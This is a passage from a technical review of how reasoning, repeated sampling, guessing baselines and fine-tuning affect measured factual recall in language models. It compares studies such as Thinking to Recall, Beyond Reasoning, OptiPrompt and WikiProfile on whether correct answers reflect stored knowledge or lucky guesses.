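This raises the possibility that the training improved recall itself and the reasoning was incidental. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer without reasoning, and removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 34.1%. Prompting the models to reason before they had this training produced smaller, inconsistent gains. Recall can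 evidently improve substantially without a reasoning trace, but the two studies used different models and marking, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues also found that the trained models needed only one or two samples to match the original models' results with 16 or 32, but the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 samples. The training mainly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. In *Thinking to Recall*, by contrast, the gap often grew with the number of samples, $k$, which suggests that reasoning brings up some answers that repeated sampling would rarely or never find.

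### Remembered or inferred

A right answer after reasoning may come from memory, or the model may have worked it out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues give the example of where the band Oasis played its first show. A model that doesn't store the answer might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and reasonably infer that the show was at the Boardwalk.

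To tell these apart, Calderon and colleagues used their test of whether a model can supply a fact in its original context. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that passed this test but that the models couldn't otherwise answer reliably. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that failed the test. (The gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions, which the section on missing facts covers.)

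Reasoning might only make answers more varied, so that one of them is more often right by luck. If so, more questions should have at least one right answer among eight samples, but the number with nearly all eight right should not rise. In the models trained to reason, both numbers rose. In the Gemma 3 models of 4 billion parameters and above, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, more questions had at least one right answer but fewer had nearly all eight right. Greater variety may therefore explain much of the benefit in those models.

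Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they already store. The difference in recovery rates supports this, but not decisively, as they partly acknowledge. Inference would also fail more often on facts that aren't stored, because a model that lacks a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

Reading the trace doesn't settle the question either. The filler experiments show that useful computation can leave no sign in the text, and a trace that only names Kipling gives no indication of how the model reached him. It is more informative to use facts that resist inference. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an arbitrary fact that nothing else helps to predict, such as a particular person's birthday. For a question $c$ with right answer $A$, they prove that

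$$I(A; \hat R \mid c) \le I(A; \hat p \mid c),$$

where $\hat p$ is the trained model, $\hat R$ is its final answer after any amount of reasoning or sampling, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the model holds no information about such a fact, reasoning can only produce a guess. A gain on spouses or birthdays is therefore better evidence of recall than a gain on nationalities or genres, provided that it exceeds the rate of lucky guesses.

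### A fair budget

Comparing 100 reasoned answers with 100 direct ones gives reasoning far more computation. A simple correction is to match the number of generated tokens. If a trace averages $T_c$ tokens and an answer $T_a$, then $k$ reasoned answers cost as much as

$$k' = k \cdot \frac{T_c + T_a}{T_a}$$

direct ones. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 192 reasoning tokens per SimpleQA question on its lowest setting. If an answer takes 8 tokens, one reasoned answer costs as much as 25 direct ones, and the fair comparison for pass@100 without reasoning is pass@4 with it. The pass@k curves in *Thinking to Recall* compare the two modes at equal $k$, so they show what reasoning adds to each sample but not whether it is the best use of a fixed budget.

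For the same number of tokens, the better method depends on whether someone can recognise the right answer. Yang and colleagues compared one reasoned answer with a majority vote over 32 direct answers, which take roughly the same number of tokens if the reasoning trace is a few hundred tokens long. Reasoning generally did better, because the vote barely improved on a single direct answer. But on Natural Questions, 16 to 32 direct answers included a right one about as often as the model trained by reinforcement learning answered correctly, well above the accuracy with reasoning. Reasoning was therefore the better use of tokens for a user who needs one answer, while plain sampling found more right answers for a tester who has the gold answers or an attacker who can check candidates. These results come from older models that reasoned only on request, and models trained to reason may do better.

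Research on other tasks confirms that comparing methods at the same token budget can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that at comparable token budgets, skipping the reasoning trace gave better results as $k$ increased. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of school arithmetic problems with its reasoning mode off and a limit of 256 tokens, and it scored lower with reasoning on, even with twice the limit. But its answers averaged 147 tokens with the mode off, so they presumably included some working, unlike a direct answer to a factual question.

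A budget also needs to account for questions that the model declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to say "I don't know" when unsure. The table shows their SimpleQA results with reasoning off and on. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, gives the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
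|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |

GPT-5 improved on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost ten points of accuracy, but mostly by attempting more questions, and the answers it gave were hardly more likely to be correct than before. A direct-answer baseline that had to answer every question might have achieved much of the same gain.

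Reasoning for longer brought little further improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B on SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points with longer reasoning, and 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions the model had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model wrote "maybe in 2005", added invented details, and then wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. For recall, a few hundred tokens of reasoning seem to provide most of the benefit. A tester with more compute available should compare taking more samples with using longer traces before choosing either.

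## Telling recovered knowledge from lucky guesses

A model is more likely to produce a right answer at least once if it is sampled more times or allowed to reason. The main objection to counting these answers as knowledge is that a model can get many of them with very little information. For example, a model with no information about a footballer can guess goalkeeper, defender, midfielder and forward as the player's position, and one of them will usually be right. The same objection applies to Hits@k and perfect-selection accuracy, because they also give credit for one right answer among many candidates.

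### Guessing blindly

Suppose that a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model picks one at random on each of $k$ tries. Each try misses with probability $1 - 1/m$, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

A model that guesses uniformly at random among $m$ possible answers has an 87% chance of at least one hit in 100 tries when $m = 50$, but a 1% chance when $m = 10{,}000$. A single hit in 100 samples is therefore almost no evidence that a model knows a musician's genre, but much better evidence that it knows a musician's spouse.

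*Beyond Pass@k* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got every problem in a set of probability problems right at least once in 8,192 tries. The answers took only 30 different values. By the formula, guessing blindly among them would succeed 99.9% of the time within 200 tries.

Real answers are rarely equally likely, which makes guessing easier. If $p_a$ is the share of questions whose answer is $a$, and the model guesses each answer in the same proportion, the expected success rate is

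$$\sum_a p_a \left[ 1 - (1 - p_a)^k \right].$$

In an invented relation, half the gold answers are "French" and 500 other answers share the rest equally. A hundred guesses per question would include the gold answer for 55% of the questions, compared with 18% if all 501 answers were equally likely. Counting the possible answers can therefore badly understate how easy a relation is to guess.

### Offering the commonest answers

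A stronger baseline uses no model and answers every question about a relation with the same $k$ answers, the most common ones for that relation. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) compared this baseline with up to 1,000 samples from four Google models on 128 EntityQuestions items, taking the most common answers from the dataset's training questions. For all four models, the baseline overtook the samples once $k$ was large enough.

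The result depended heavily on the relation. The number of distinct training answers ranged from 52 for players' positions to 9,608 for people's children. The list did better on the relations with the fewest answers, and sampling did better on the two with the most, children and spouses.

Yona's team also tried taking the first ten answers from the model and the rest from the list. This usually beat sampling alone, even on the relations with the most answers. They suggest that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than guess, so nearly all the benefit of sampling comes early.

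The comparison favours the list, though, because the list never repeats an answer, whereas 1,000 samples at a temperature of 0.7 may contain only a few dozen different ones. The list also reflects statistics about the dataset that the model may never have seen. A model that scores below the list may still know something, but its score at that $k$ isn't evidence that it does.

To measure what a model adds, Yona and colleagues rescale its score. If $C$ is the share of questions with at least one right answer and $g$ is the baseline's share, the rescaled score is

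$$\frac{C - g}{1 - g}.$$

The same formula follows if we suppose that the model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Then $C = K + (1 - K)g$, which can be solved for $K$. The correction assumes that the questions the model doesn't know are as easy to guess as the average question. If the facts it knows are also the easiest to guess, the correction underestimates $K$.

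In the unlearning test from the opening section, the guessing rate comes from the model retrained without the facts. At 128 samples, the treated model's 12-point lead becomes 33% after correction, because the retrained model's correct guesses leave far fewer questions on which the treated model could show an advantage. At one sample, the correction changes almost nothing.

### Prompts that learn the answers

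Searching for better prompts can also introduce guessing. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed this in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* with their method, OptiPrompt. A model receives each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. OptiPrompt replaces the words of the prompt with embeddings that need not match any real word. It adjusts these embeddings, but not BERT's weights, until BERT gives high probability to the right answers on a set of training facts. Each relation had 800 training facts, none of them in the LAMA test.

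OptiPrompt got 48.6% of LAMA right, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier method, AutoPrompt, which searches for real tokens that work well. If LAMA scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, as they are usually read, this would mean that BERT stores 6.4 percentage points more of these facts than anyone had shown before.

Zhong and colleagues then asked how many LAMA facts one could predict from the training facts without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for the relation got 17.3% right. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On the manufacturer relation, these clues raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.0%.

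To find out whether prompts can learn such patterns too, the researchers repeated the search on two altered versions of BERT. One had random weights throughout, so it stored no facts. The other kept most of its weights but had random token embeddings. OptiPrompt found prompts that produced some right answers from both versions, mostly by making the model give the most common answer every time. AutoPrompt did so only for the second.

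These controls probably understate the problem, because an intact model is easier to steer. On the intact BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, for positions that people have held, contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and always produced "bishop".

Zhong and colleagues therefore split LAMA into predictable facts and the rest. They counted a fact as predictable if either the name-based classifier or a damaged BERT trained directly on the training facts got it right.

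| Accuracy on LAMA | Handwritten prompts | Prompts found by Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Other facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beats the prompts found by Jiang and colleagues by 21 points on the predictable facts but by only 1 point on the others, so most of the extra knowledge it seems to find was learned from the training data. OptiPrompt gains a further 7.4 points on the predictable facts and 6.3 on the others, which suggests that its prompts also bring out more of what BERT stores.

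The split is imperfect because BERT may well know some of the predictable facts, and a better classifier might predict some of the others.

Handwritten prompts aren't trained on facts, but a model can still use clues in the question. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may know where the author was born, or it may only have inferred the country from a Swedish-sounding name. They built datasets that separate exact recall from such shortcuts and from guesswork, and found that exact recall depended on processing in the middle layers, while shortcuts and guesses depended more on late layers at the final token. For an open model, this difference could help identify guesses that look like knowledge in the output.

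### Training on other facts

If a model stores a fact but rarely produces it, training on unrelated facts might make the fact easier to recall. Yang and colleagues tested this with the reinforcement learning described in the previous section, which rewarded right answers given without reasoning. Before training, they measured each fact's accessibility, meaning how often the correct answer appeared in 128 samples. Then, among the questions that greedy decoding had got wrong, they counted how many the trained model got right.

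On Natural Questions, training repaired about 52% of the failed questions whose answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of those whose answer had appeared at least 65 times. When the answer had never appeared, training still repaired 6% to 13% of the failed questions, depending on the model.

The training facts didn't include the tested ones, so the model can't simply have learned these answers in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model already stored the answers and that training made them more probable. This fits the pass@k results in the previous section, where the trained models' lead shrank at large numbers of samples. However, easily guessed answers would also shrink the lead.

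The strong link between accessibility and repair isn't enough to show recall. If a question has ten equally plausible answers, a model that knew nothing about the subject would produce about 13 hits in 128 samples, which puts the question in the 9-to-16 group. Another blind guess after training would be right 10% of the time, well below 52%. But if the model learned during training which of the ten answers is usually right, it could do much better without knowing anything more about the subject.

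Taking a majority vote over 32 samples from the original model helped little, and 64 samples were no better. If training had only raised the probability of the answers the model already ranked first, it would have helped about as little as voting, so it must have moved other answers to the top.

### Better guessing or better recall?

Zhong's results raise the question of whether Yang's models learned common answers from their training questions. When Yang and colleagues removed overlapping questions, they kept those that shared an answer but were about different subjects. That is reasonable for testing whether the model had seen the fact, but the models could still have learned which answers are common.

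A comparison with plain imitation helps here. Yang's team also trained the models to copy the gold answers to the same training questions, which should teach common answers at least as directly as rewards do. The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out questions, in percentage points:

| Test and training method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, imitation | −0.7 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
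| Natural Questions, reinforcement learning | +16.2 | +14.1 | +12.7 |
| PopQA, imitation | +6.0 | +4.7 | +5.1 |
| PopQA, reinforcement learning | +7.9 | +6.4 | +5.3 |
| SimpleQA, reinforcement learning | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

Imitation accounts for little of the gain from reinforcement learning on Natural Questions, which consists of real web searches on all kinds of subjects. On PopQA, it accounts for about three-quarters or more of the gain. PopQA asks about only a few relations, such as occupation and genre, so knowing the common answers helps a lot. Better guessing may therefore explain much of the PopQA result, but it is a poor explanation for the Natural Questions result.

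Accuracy on SimpleQA didn't improve. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since the models almost never answered its questions correctly in training. That can't be the whole reason, because models trained on the other datasets received plenty of rewards and still didn't improve much on SimpleQA. The models may not store these facts. The gains on other datasets may also have come partly from answers that are easier to guess than SimpleQA's.

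Yang and colleagues trained models only on questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples. This produced about 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 70% for partly accessible facts and 31% for highly accessible ones. They explain that correct answers still appeared occasionally during training, and that the rewards then made them more common. Since the gain shows up on other facts, the model must have learned something general, which could be better retrieval of what it stores, better guessing, or a change in how it writes answers.

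### How much is answer style?

A model can also score higher by writing the same answers in a form the grader accepts. This explained much of the gain that Ma and Hewitt reported under exact matching. They add that their trained model sometimes seemed to "just guess more accurately" after brief reasoning.

Yang and colleagues used a model judge, which should reduce this problem, and checked it by hand on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after:

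| Answers marked right, out of 100 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 |
| Model judge | 45 | 59 |

The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the trained models hadn't learned to fool it. But its agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%, which is a reason to doubt the size of the gain from training, though Yang and colleagues find it reassuring. The judge missed 11 right answers before training and only 5 afterwards, so it measured an improvement of 14 points where people found 8.

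If the same thing happened across the full tests, clearer answers would account for 6 points of improvement, roughly half the average gain of about 11.5 points for the two models and two datasets in this check. The counts are small enough that the difference between 11 and 5 could be chance, so a larger check by hand would be worthwhile.

The zero-hit group, the questions whose answers never appeared, is the weakest part of the evidence for buried knowledge because the judge's errors matter most there. Before training, the judge rejected 55 of the 100 answers, and people accepted 11 of those 55. Some questions may therefore have counted as failures because the model kept giving a right answer in a form that the judge rejected. This can't happen often, since a question joins the group only if the judge rejects all 128 samples, but even a few such cases could account for part of a repair rate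 of only 6% to 13%.

One experiment counts slightly against the style explanation. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1 to 4 points. If copying the dataset's way of writing answers were enough, this reward should have worked well. But exact matching also gives the model far fewer rewards to learn from, and Yang and colleagues attribute the small gain to this.

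For Natural Questions, the most plausible reading is that the models wrote clearer answers and also became better at retrieving facts they had previously produced only some of the time.

### Predicting which facts a model will learn

If correct answers among a model's samples reflect stored knowledge, they should predict how easily the model learns the same facts in training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of abnormalities seen in patients that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They drew 50 samples per term from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 1, then trained the model on 800 terms and their codes for 20 rounds.

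The model learned 98.4% of the terms with at least one correct sample, after 2.9 rounds on average, and 69.7% of the terms with none, after 11.4 rounds. Terms with correct answers in at least 10% of samples took one round on average, while those with a lower but nonzero share took 3.4.

Random guessing can't explain the hits. The catalogue has 18,961 terms, so 50 random codes would include the right one 0.3% of the time. A second experiment used the Gene Ontology, which has 39,354 terms. Among about 380 terms that the model had got wrong and that the researchers kept out of training, 40 had at least one right sample, whereas random guessing would produce fewer than one such term.

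The model might still favour codes that appear often in medical papers, as a guesser would. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for this by including the frequency of each code and term in their analysis. Common codes were easier to learn, but a hit among the samples still raised the rate of learning by a factor of about 2.7.

The terms kept out of training are a closer parallel to Yang's study. After training on other terms, the model got 22 of 379 right at some point, and nearly all of those 22 had produced a hit beforehand. This supports the idea that training can bring out weakly stored facts, but some of the gains may be borderline answers that moved in and out of first place. A term counted if the model got it right after any one of the 20 rounds, even if it was wrong again later. The model also went wrong at some point on 24 of the 43 terms it had originally got right, and these losses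 were more frequent among terms outside the training set.

How accessible a fact is also depends on the version of the model. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked Gemma 3 27B for the areas of 100 places, with 8 to 12 samples per wording. Before instruction tuning, at least one sample came within 5% of the right figure for 95 places. After tuning, the same prompts produced a sample that close for only 69. They conclude that the tuned model forgot facts, but the drop may also be due to less varied samples.

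### Controls that separate the explanations

The most useful control for sampled answers estimates how often the model would hit the right answer without using anything it knows about the particular subject. It adapts the check suggested earlier for top-ranked tokens:

1. The tester draws $k$ samples for every question about one relation, such as spouses.
2. For each question, the software checks whether the samples contain that question's gold answer.
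3. It then checks the same samples against the gold answers to other questions, leaving out pairs that share an answer.
4. The average hit rate in step 3 is the guessing rate $g$, which the tester can put into the correction formula.

Swapping subjects within a relation reveals the answers a model tends to give regardless of the subject, which a list taken from the dataset may not contain. Two earlier papers use similar baselines. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) measures how probable the target answer is under random prompts of the same type. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) scores each answer without the question. Swapping subjects is stricter than removing the question, because the prompt still indicates what type of answer to give.

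Random swaps don't control for clues in a name. If Astrid Lindgren's samples contain "Sweden" and a Brazilian footballer's don't, the difference may come from the names alone. The tester can fix this by swapping only between similar subjects, such as two Swedish writers of the same period, and asking for something more specific than a country. Suppose samples contain the right spouse for 60% of subjects, a random subject's spouse for 5%, and a similar subject's spouse for 20%. The score corrected for guessing is 50% using the similar-subject rate, compared with 58% using the random-subject rate. For relations with few possible answers, leaving out shared answers makes the guessing rate too low, so the tester should also run the list of most common answers.

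Requiring a right answer more than once takes less compute but is less informative. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) accepts a fact only if the model gets it right under two independent wordings. If a guess is right 5% of the time and the two attempts are independent, both are right only 0.25% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a name that hints at the answer or a very common answer helps under both wordings.

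Filtering answers by repetition also removes correct ones. Khalil and Mourad kept only answers that recurred across samples, but on lists of award winners they couldn't distinguish a real winner named in 3 of 64 samples from an invented one. They added a step in which the model judged each rare candidate. On new data, the model scored a real winner above a false one 75% of the time, so many errors remained.

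Questions about events after a model's training ended can check the whole procedure, since the model can't have stored the answers. *LUMOS* tested three OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions of this kind, and they got 33% to 44% right, compared with 70% to 83% on questions written from their training text. The largest model did best on the unseen events, even though the researchers had removed every question that any of the three could answer without seeing the answer options. Stronger models are evidently better at guessing, so a guessing rate measured on a weak model is too low for a strong one.

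Training studies such as Yang's need another control, modelled on Zhong's random versions of BERT. The researchers could train a second copy of the model with the gold answers shuffled among questions of the same relation. This copy could still learn from the rewards what type of answer to give, its usual form and which answers are common, but not which answer belongs to which subject. People would then mark the answers from both copies without knowing which copy gave them. Any gain the second copy made on held-out questions would measure how much of the first copy's improvement doesn't require better recall.

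## Missing facts and facts the model fails to recall

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored a fact, or because it stored the fact and failed to recall it. A missing fact has to be supplied through more training or a document to consult, while a stored one may only need another attempt. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about which problem is more common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon et al.) finds that the strongest models store nearly all the facts tested but often can't recall them. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz et al.) finds that most of its test facts are unknown to every model tested, and finds no sizeable store of unexpressed knowledge.

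### The encoding test

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. It has 2,150 facts, with ten tasks for each. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text.

Two of the tasks test encoding, meaning whether the fact is in the model's weights. The model receives the passage up to the object, typically about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed, and ends with "along with bassist". The correct continuation is Bobby Paterson.

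Four more tasks test knowledge without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object (the bassist), and two reverse questions ask for the subject (the band Paterson helped form). The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The model responds to each task eight times at temperature 1. The grade $g$ is the share of right answers among those that the judge marked clearly right or wrong. If $E$ is the pair of encoding tasks and $Q$ the four knowledge questions, then

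$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5.$$

One success is therefore enough for encoding, but a known fact must pass all four questions. Models never reason in the encoding tasks, because they might infer the fact instead of reproducing it. They answer the knowledge questions both with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
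|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 10.4% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 56.7% |

The full study covers 13 models and more than 4 million responses. Across the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. In their August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly store more facts, and that future gains may come from making better use of what models already store.

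### What the encoding test can and can't establish

The criterion for knowledge is stricter than the criterion for encoding, and this alone creates part of the gap between them. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though all the tasks are equally hard. Real results aren't independent, but the size of the recall problem still depends on how many questions the model must answer correctly for each fact. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%.

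Although the passage never contains the answer, it could also help a model guess it. For example, a hundred words about a Glasgow band may be enough for a model that has only partly learned the bassist's name to produce it. The researchers told Gemini-2.5-Pro to select only objects that a reader couldn't guess from the text, but they did not measure how often guessing works.

Two results suggest that the passages don't make the answers obvious. Gemma 3 1B received the same passages but encoded only 14% of the facts. The frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required grade rose from above 0.5 to above 0.99, so occasional lucky samples can't explain that result. However, a strong model could consistently infer an answer from the passage.

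### Maps of what five models don't know

Aijaz and colleagues used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and another in English. They asked five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters both questions and sampled eight answers at temperature 0.7. They classify a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise.

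The unknown share ranged from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even for the most popular tenth of subjects, the share was at least 58% for every model. These shares are somewhat too high because the software checked answers for accepted names and missed some correct ones. For gpt-oss-120B, a model judge accepted answers that the software had rejected in an estimated 10.7% of cases.

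The study's title refers to how much the models' unknown facts overlap. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Arabic, pairs of models from different families scored 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

Much of this contrast is due to chance. If two models each did not know a random 85% of facts, the overlap would be 0.74 for unknown facts and 0.08 for known facts. Aijaz and colleagues make this kind of comparison and find that the overlap for known facts is 5 to 12 times what chance predicts, while the overlap for unknown facts is only 1.1 to 1.6 times.

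The raw overlap is still useful in practice, because it shows that when one open model fails a question, a second will usually fail it too. Using one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's gave a precision of 0.76 to 0.99, 4 to 22 points higher than calling every fact unknown.

### Eight samples and the claim that nothing is hidden

Aijaz and colleagues consider the objection that the facts they classed as unknown might be stored but hard to recall. They reply that for 91% to 98% of these facts, none of the eight samples contained the gold answer.

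This check is weak because it uses the same eight samples that defined the facts as unknown. With eight valid samples, a fact counts as unknown only if at most one of them is right, so the check only separates zero hits from one. Eight misses also don't show that an answer is very rare. An answer with a probability of 0.1 is absent from all eight samples 43% of the time, and after eight misses the 95% upper limit on an answer's probability is about 0.31. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 makes improbable answers even rarer.

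The researchers also drew eight new samples from Gemma-4-12B for each of about 5,000 facts, and 98.9% of the facts first labeled unknown were labeled unknown again. The label is therefore stable, but a fact with one right answer in each set of eight would be labeled unknown both times.

Aijaz and colleagues' other evidence is the linear probe described in the section on choosing one answer, which separates known from unknown facts before the model writes anything. But the probe learned to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and both missing and unrecalled facts lead to wrong answers. To look for a stored answer, a probe has to score candidates, as the one in *Inside-Out* did when it ranked some never-sampled answers first. Aijaz and colleagues accept that they can't tell a missing fact from a stored one that nobody can extract, and argue that the difference doesn't matter in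 practice. That is reasonable for someone who will draw eight samples, but the difference does matter when checking whether a fact has been removed from a model.

A model can still know a word after failing to produce it many times. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions of dictionary words and asked for the words. They counted a failure only if the greedy answer and 20 samples were all wrong. Another 20 samples then produced the right word for 11.2% of the English failures and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. Compared with this retry, giving the first letter in English raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and giving the first character in Chinese raised it by 30.

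In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in 20 of 20 samples, compared with none of 20 without the hint. A first letter also narrows the search, and Xia and colleagues say their controls can't separate this effect from recall. But a large model's training data almost certainly included the word "unilateralism", whereas it may not have included an obscure fact from Arabic Wikipedia. The study therefore shows that 21 wrong answers don't prove that a fact is absent from a model, but we can't infer from it how many of Aijaz's facts are stored.

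### Where the two studies part

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, including frontier models | Five open models, 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Facts | 2,150 from Wikipedia, chosen as likely to be stored | 791,060 from Arabic Wikipedia, chosen as a hard case |
| Evidence that a fact is missing | Model fails to supply it in its original passage | Fewer than 25% of answers to a short question are right |
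| Reasoning | Off in the encoding test, on and off for questions | Each model's default, with separate on/off tests |

The definition of "unknown" explains little of the conflict. If only facts the model never answered correctly counted as unknown, gpt-oss-120B's share of unknown facts in Arabic would fall from 75% to about 69%. Reasoning also explains little, because gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B both reasoned by default, and about three-quarters of the Arabic facts were still unknown to each.

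The lack of an encoding test matters much more. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 27B failed to meet the standard for knowledge on 63% of WikiProfile's facts. Gemma-4-31B, a model of similar size, failed on 80% of the Arabic Wikipedia facts when asked in English. These rates are fairly close, though they come from different criteria. Yet Calderon and colleagues class only 23% of the WikiProfile facts as missing from the model, because it produced many of the others it had failed on when given the passages. Nobody has given Gemma-4-31B the passages for the facts it failed on.

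A third study shows that results also depend on both the facts and the models chosen. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages and separates widely documented facts about a region from facts found mainly in local sources. In the original languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86.4% of the widely documented facts right and 75.2% of the local ones, while Llama-3.1-8B got 38.4% and 29.5%. Both models did worse on local facts, but only the small model, Llama, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

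Romanou and colleagues also looked for regional facts that no model seems to have. On 13.6% of the items, 23 models together scored no better than chance in both the original language and English. This rough count misses many absent facts, because even if all the models guessed blindly and independently, they would score above chance on about half the items in either language. It also includes questions with a wrong answer key.

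The best evidence that Aijaz's facts are mostly missing from the model comes from the reasoning experiment. Turning on reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5% to 9.0%, so it recovered about 2.7% of the previously unknown facts. In WikiProfile, reasoning recovered 18% of the encoded facts that Gemma 3 12B couldn't recall directly, and at least 40% in models trained to reason. If reasoning recovers 18% of the stored facts that Gemma-4-12B can't recall directly, at most about 15% of its unrecalled Arabic facts are stored. If it recovers 40%, at most about 7% are stored. These estimates are loose because reasoning may recover fewer stored facts about obscure subjects, and some traces ran out of tokens.

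Both studies may therefore be right about the facts and models they tested. Frontier models probably store most of the facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and open models of moderate size probably lack most of the facts in Aijaz's collection. The evidence doesn't support extending either result to factual errors in general.

### How popularity changes the value of another attempt

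Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but the gap in recall was four times as large. Reasoning added more percentage points for rare facts, and more for reverse questions than for direct ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it helps most where recall is weakest. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives a different picture:

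| Encoded facts | Recalled without reasoning | Added by reasoning | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 19 points | 73% |

Reasoning recovers more rare facts than popular ones in total because the model initially misses more of them, but it is less likely to recover any given miss on a rare fact. A tester who can retry only some of the failed questions would recover more facts by starting with those about popular subjects.

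Extra reasoning helps very little with less popular facts. When Aijaz and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's average reasoning length from 73 to 1,420 tokens, the share of known facts rose from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic and from 21.2% to 22.9% in English. Nearly half of the samples at the highest setting ran out of tokens before answering, so these figures cover only the questions with enough finished answers.

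### Direction and language

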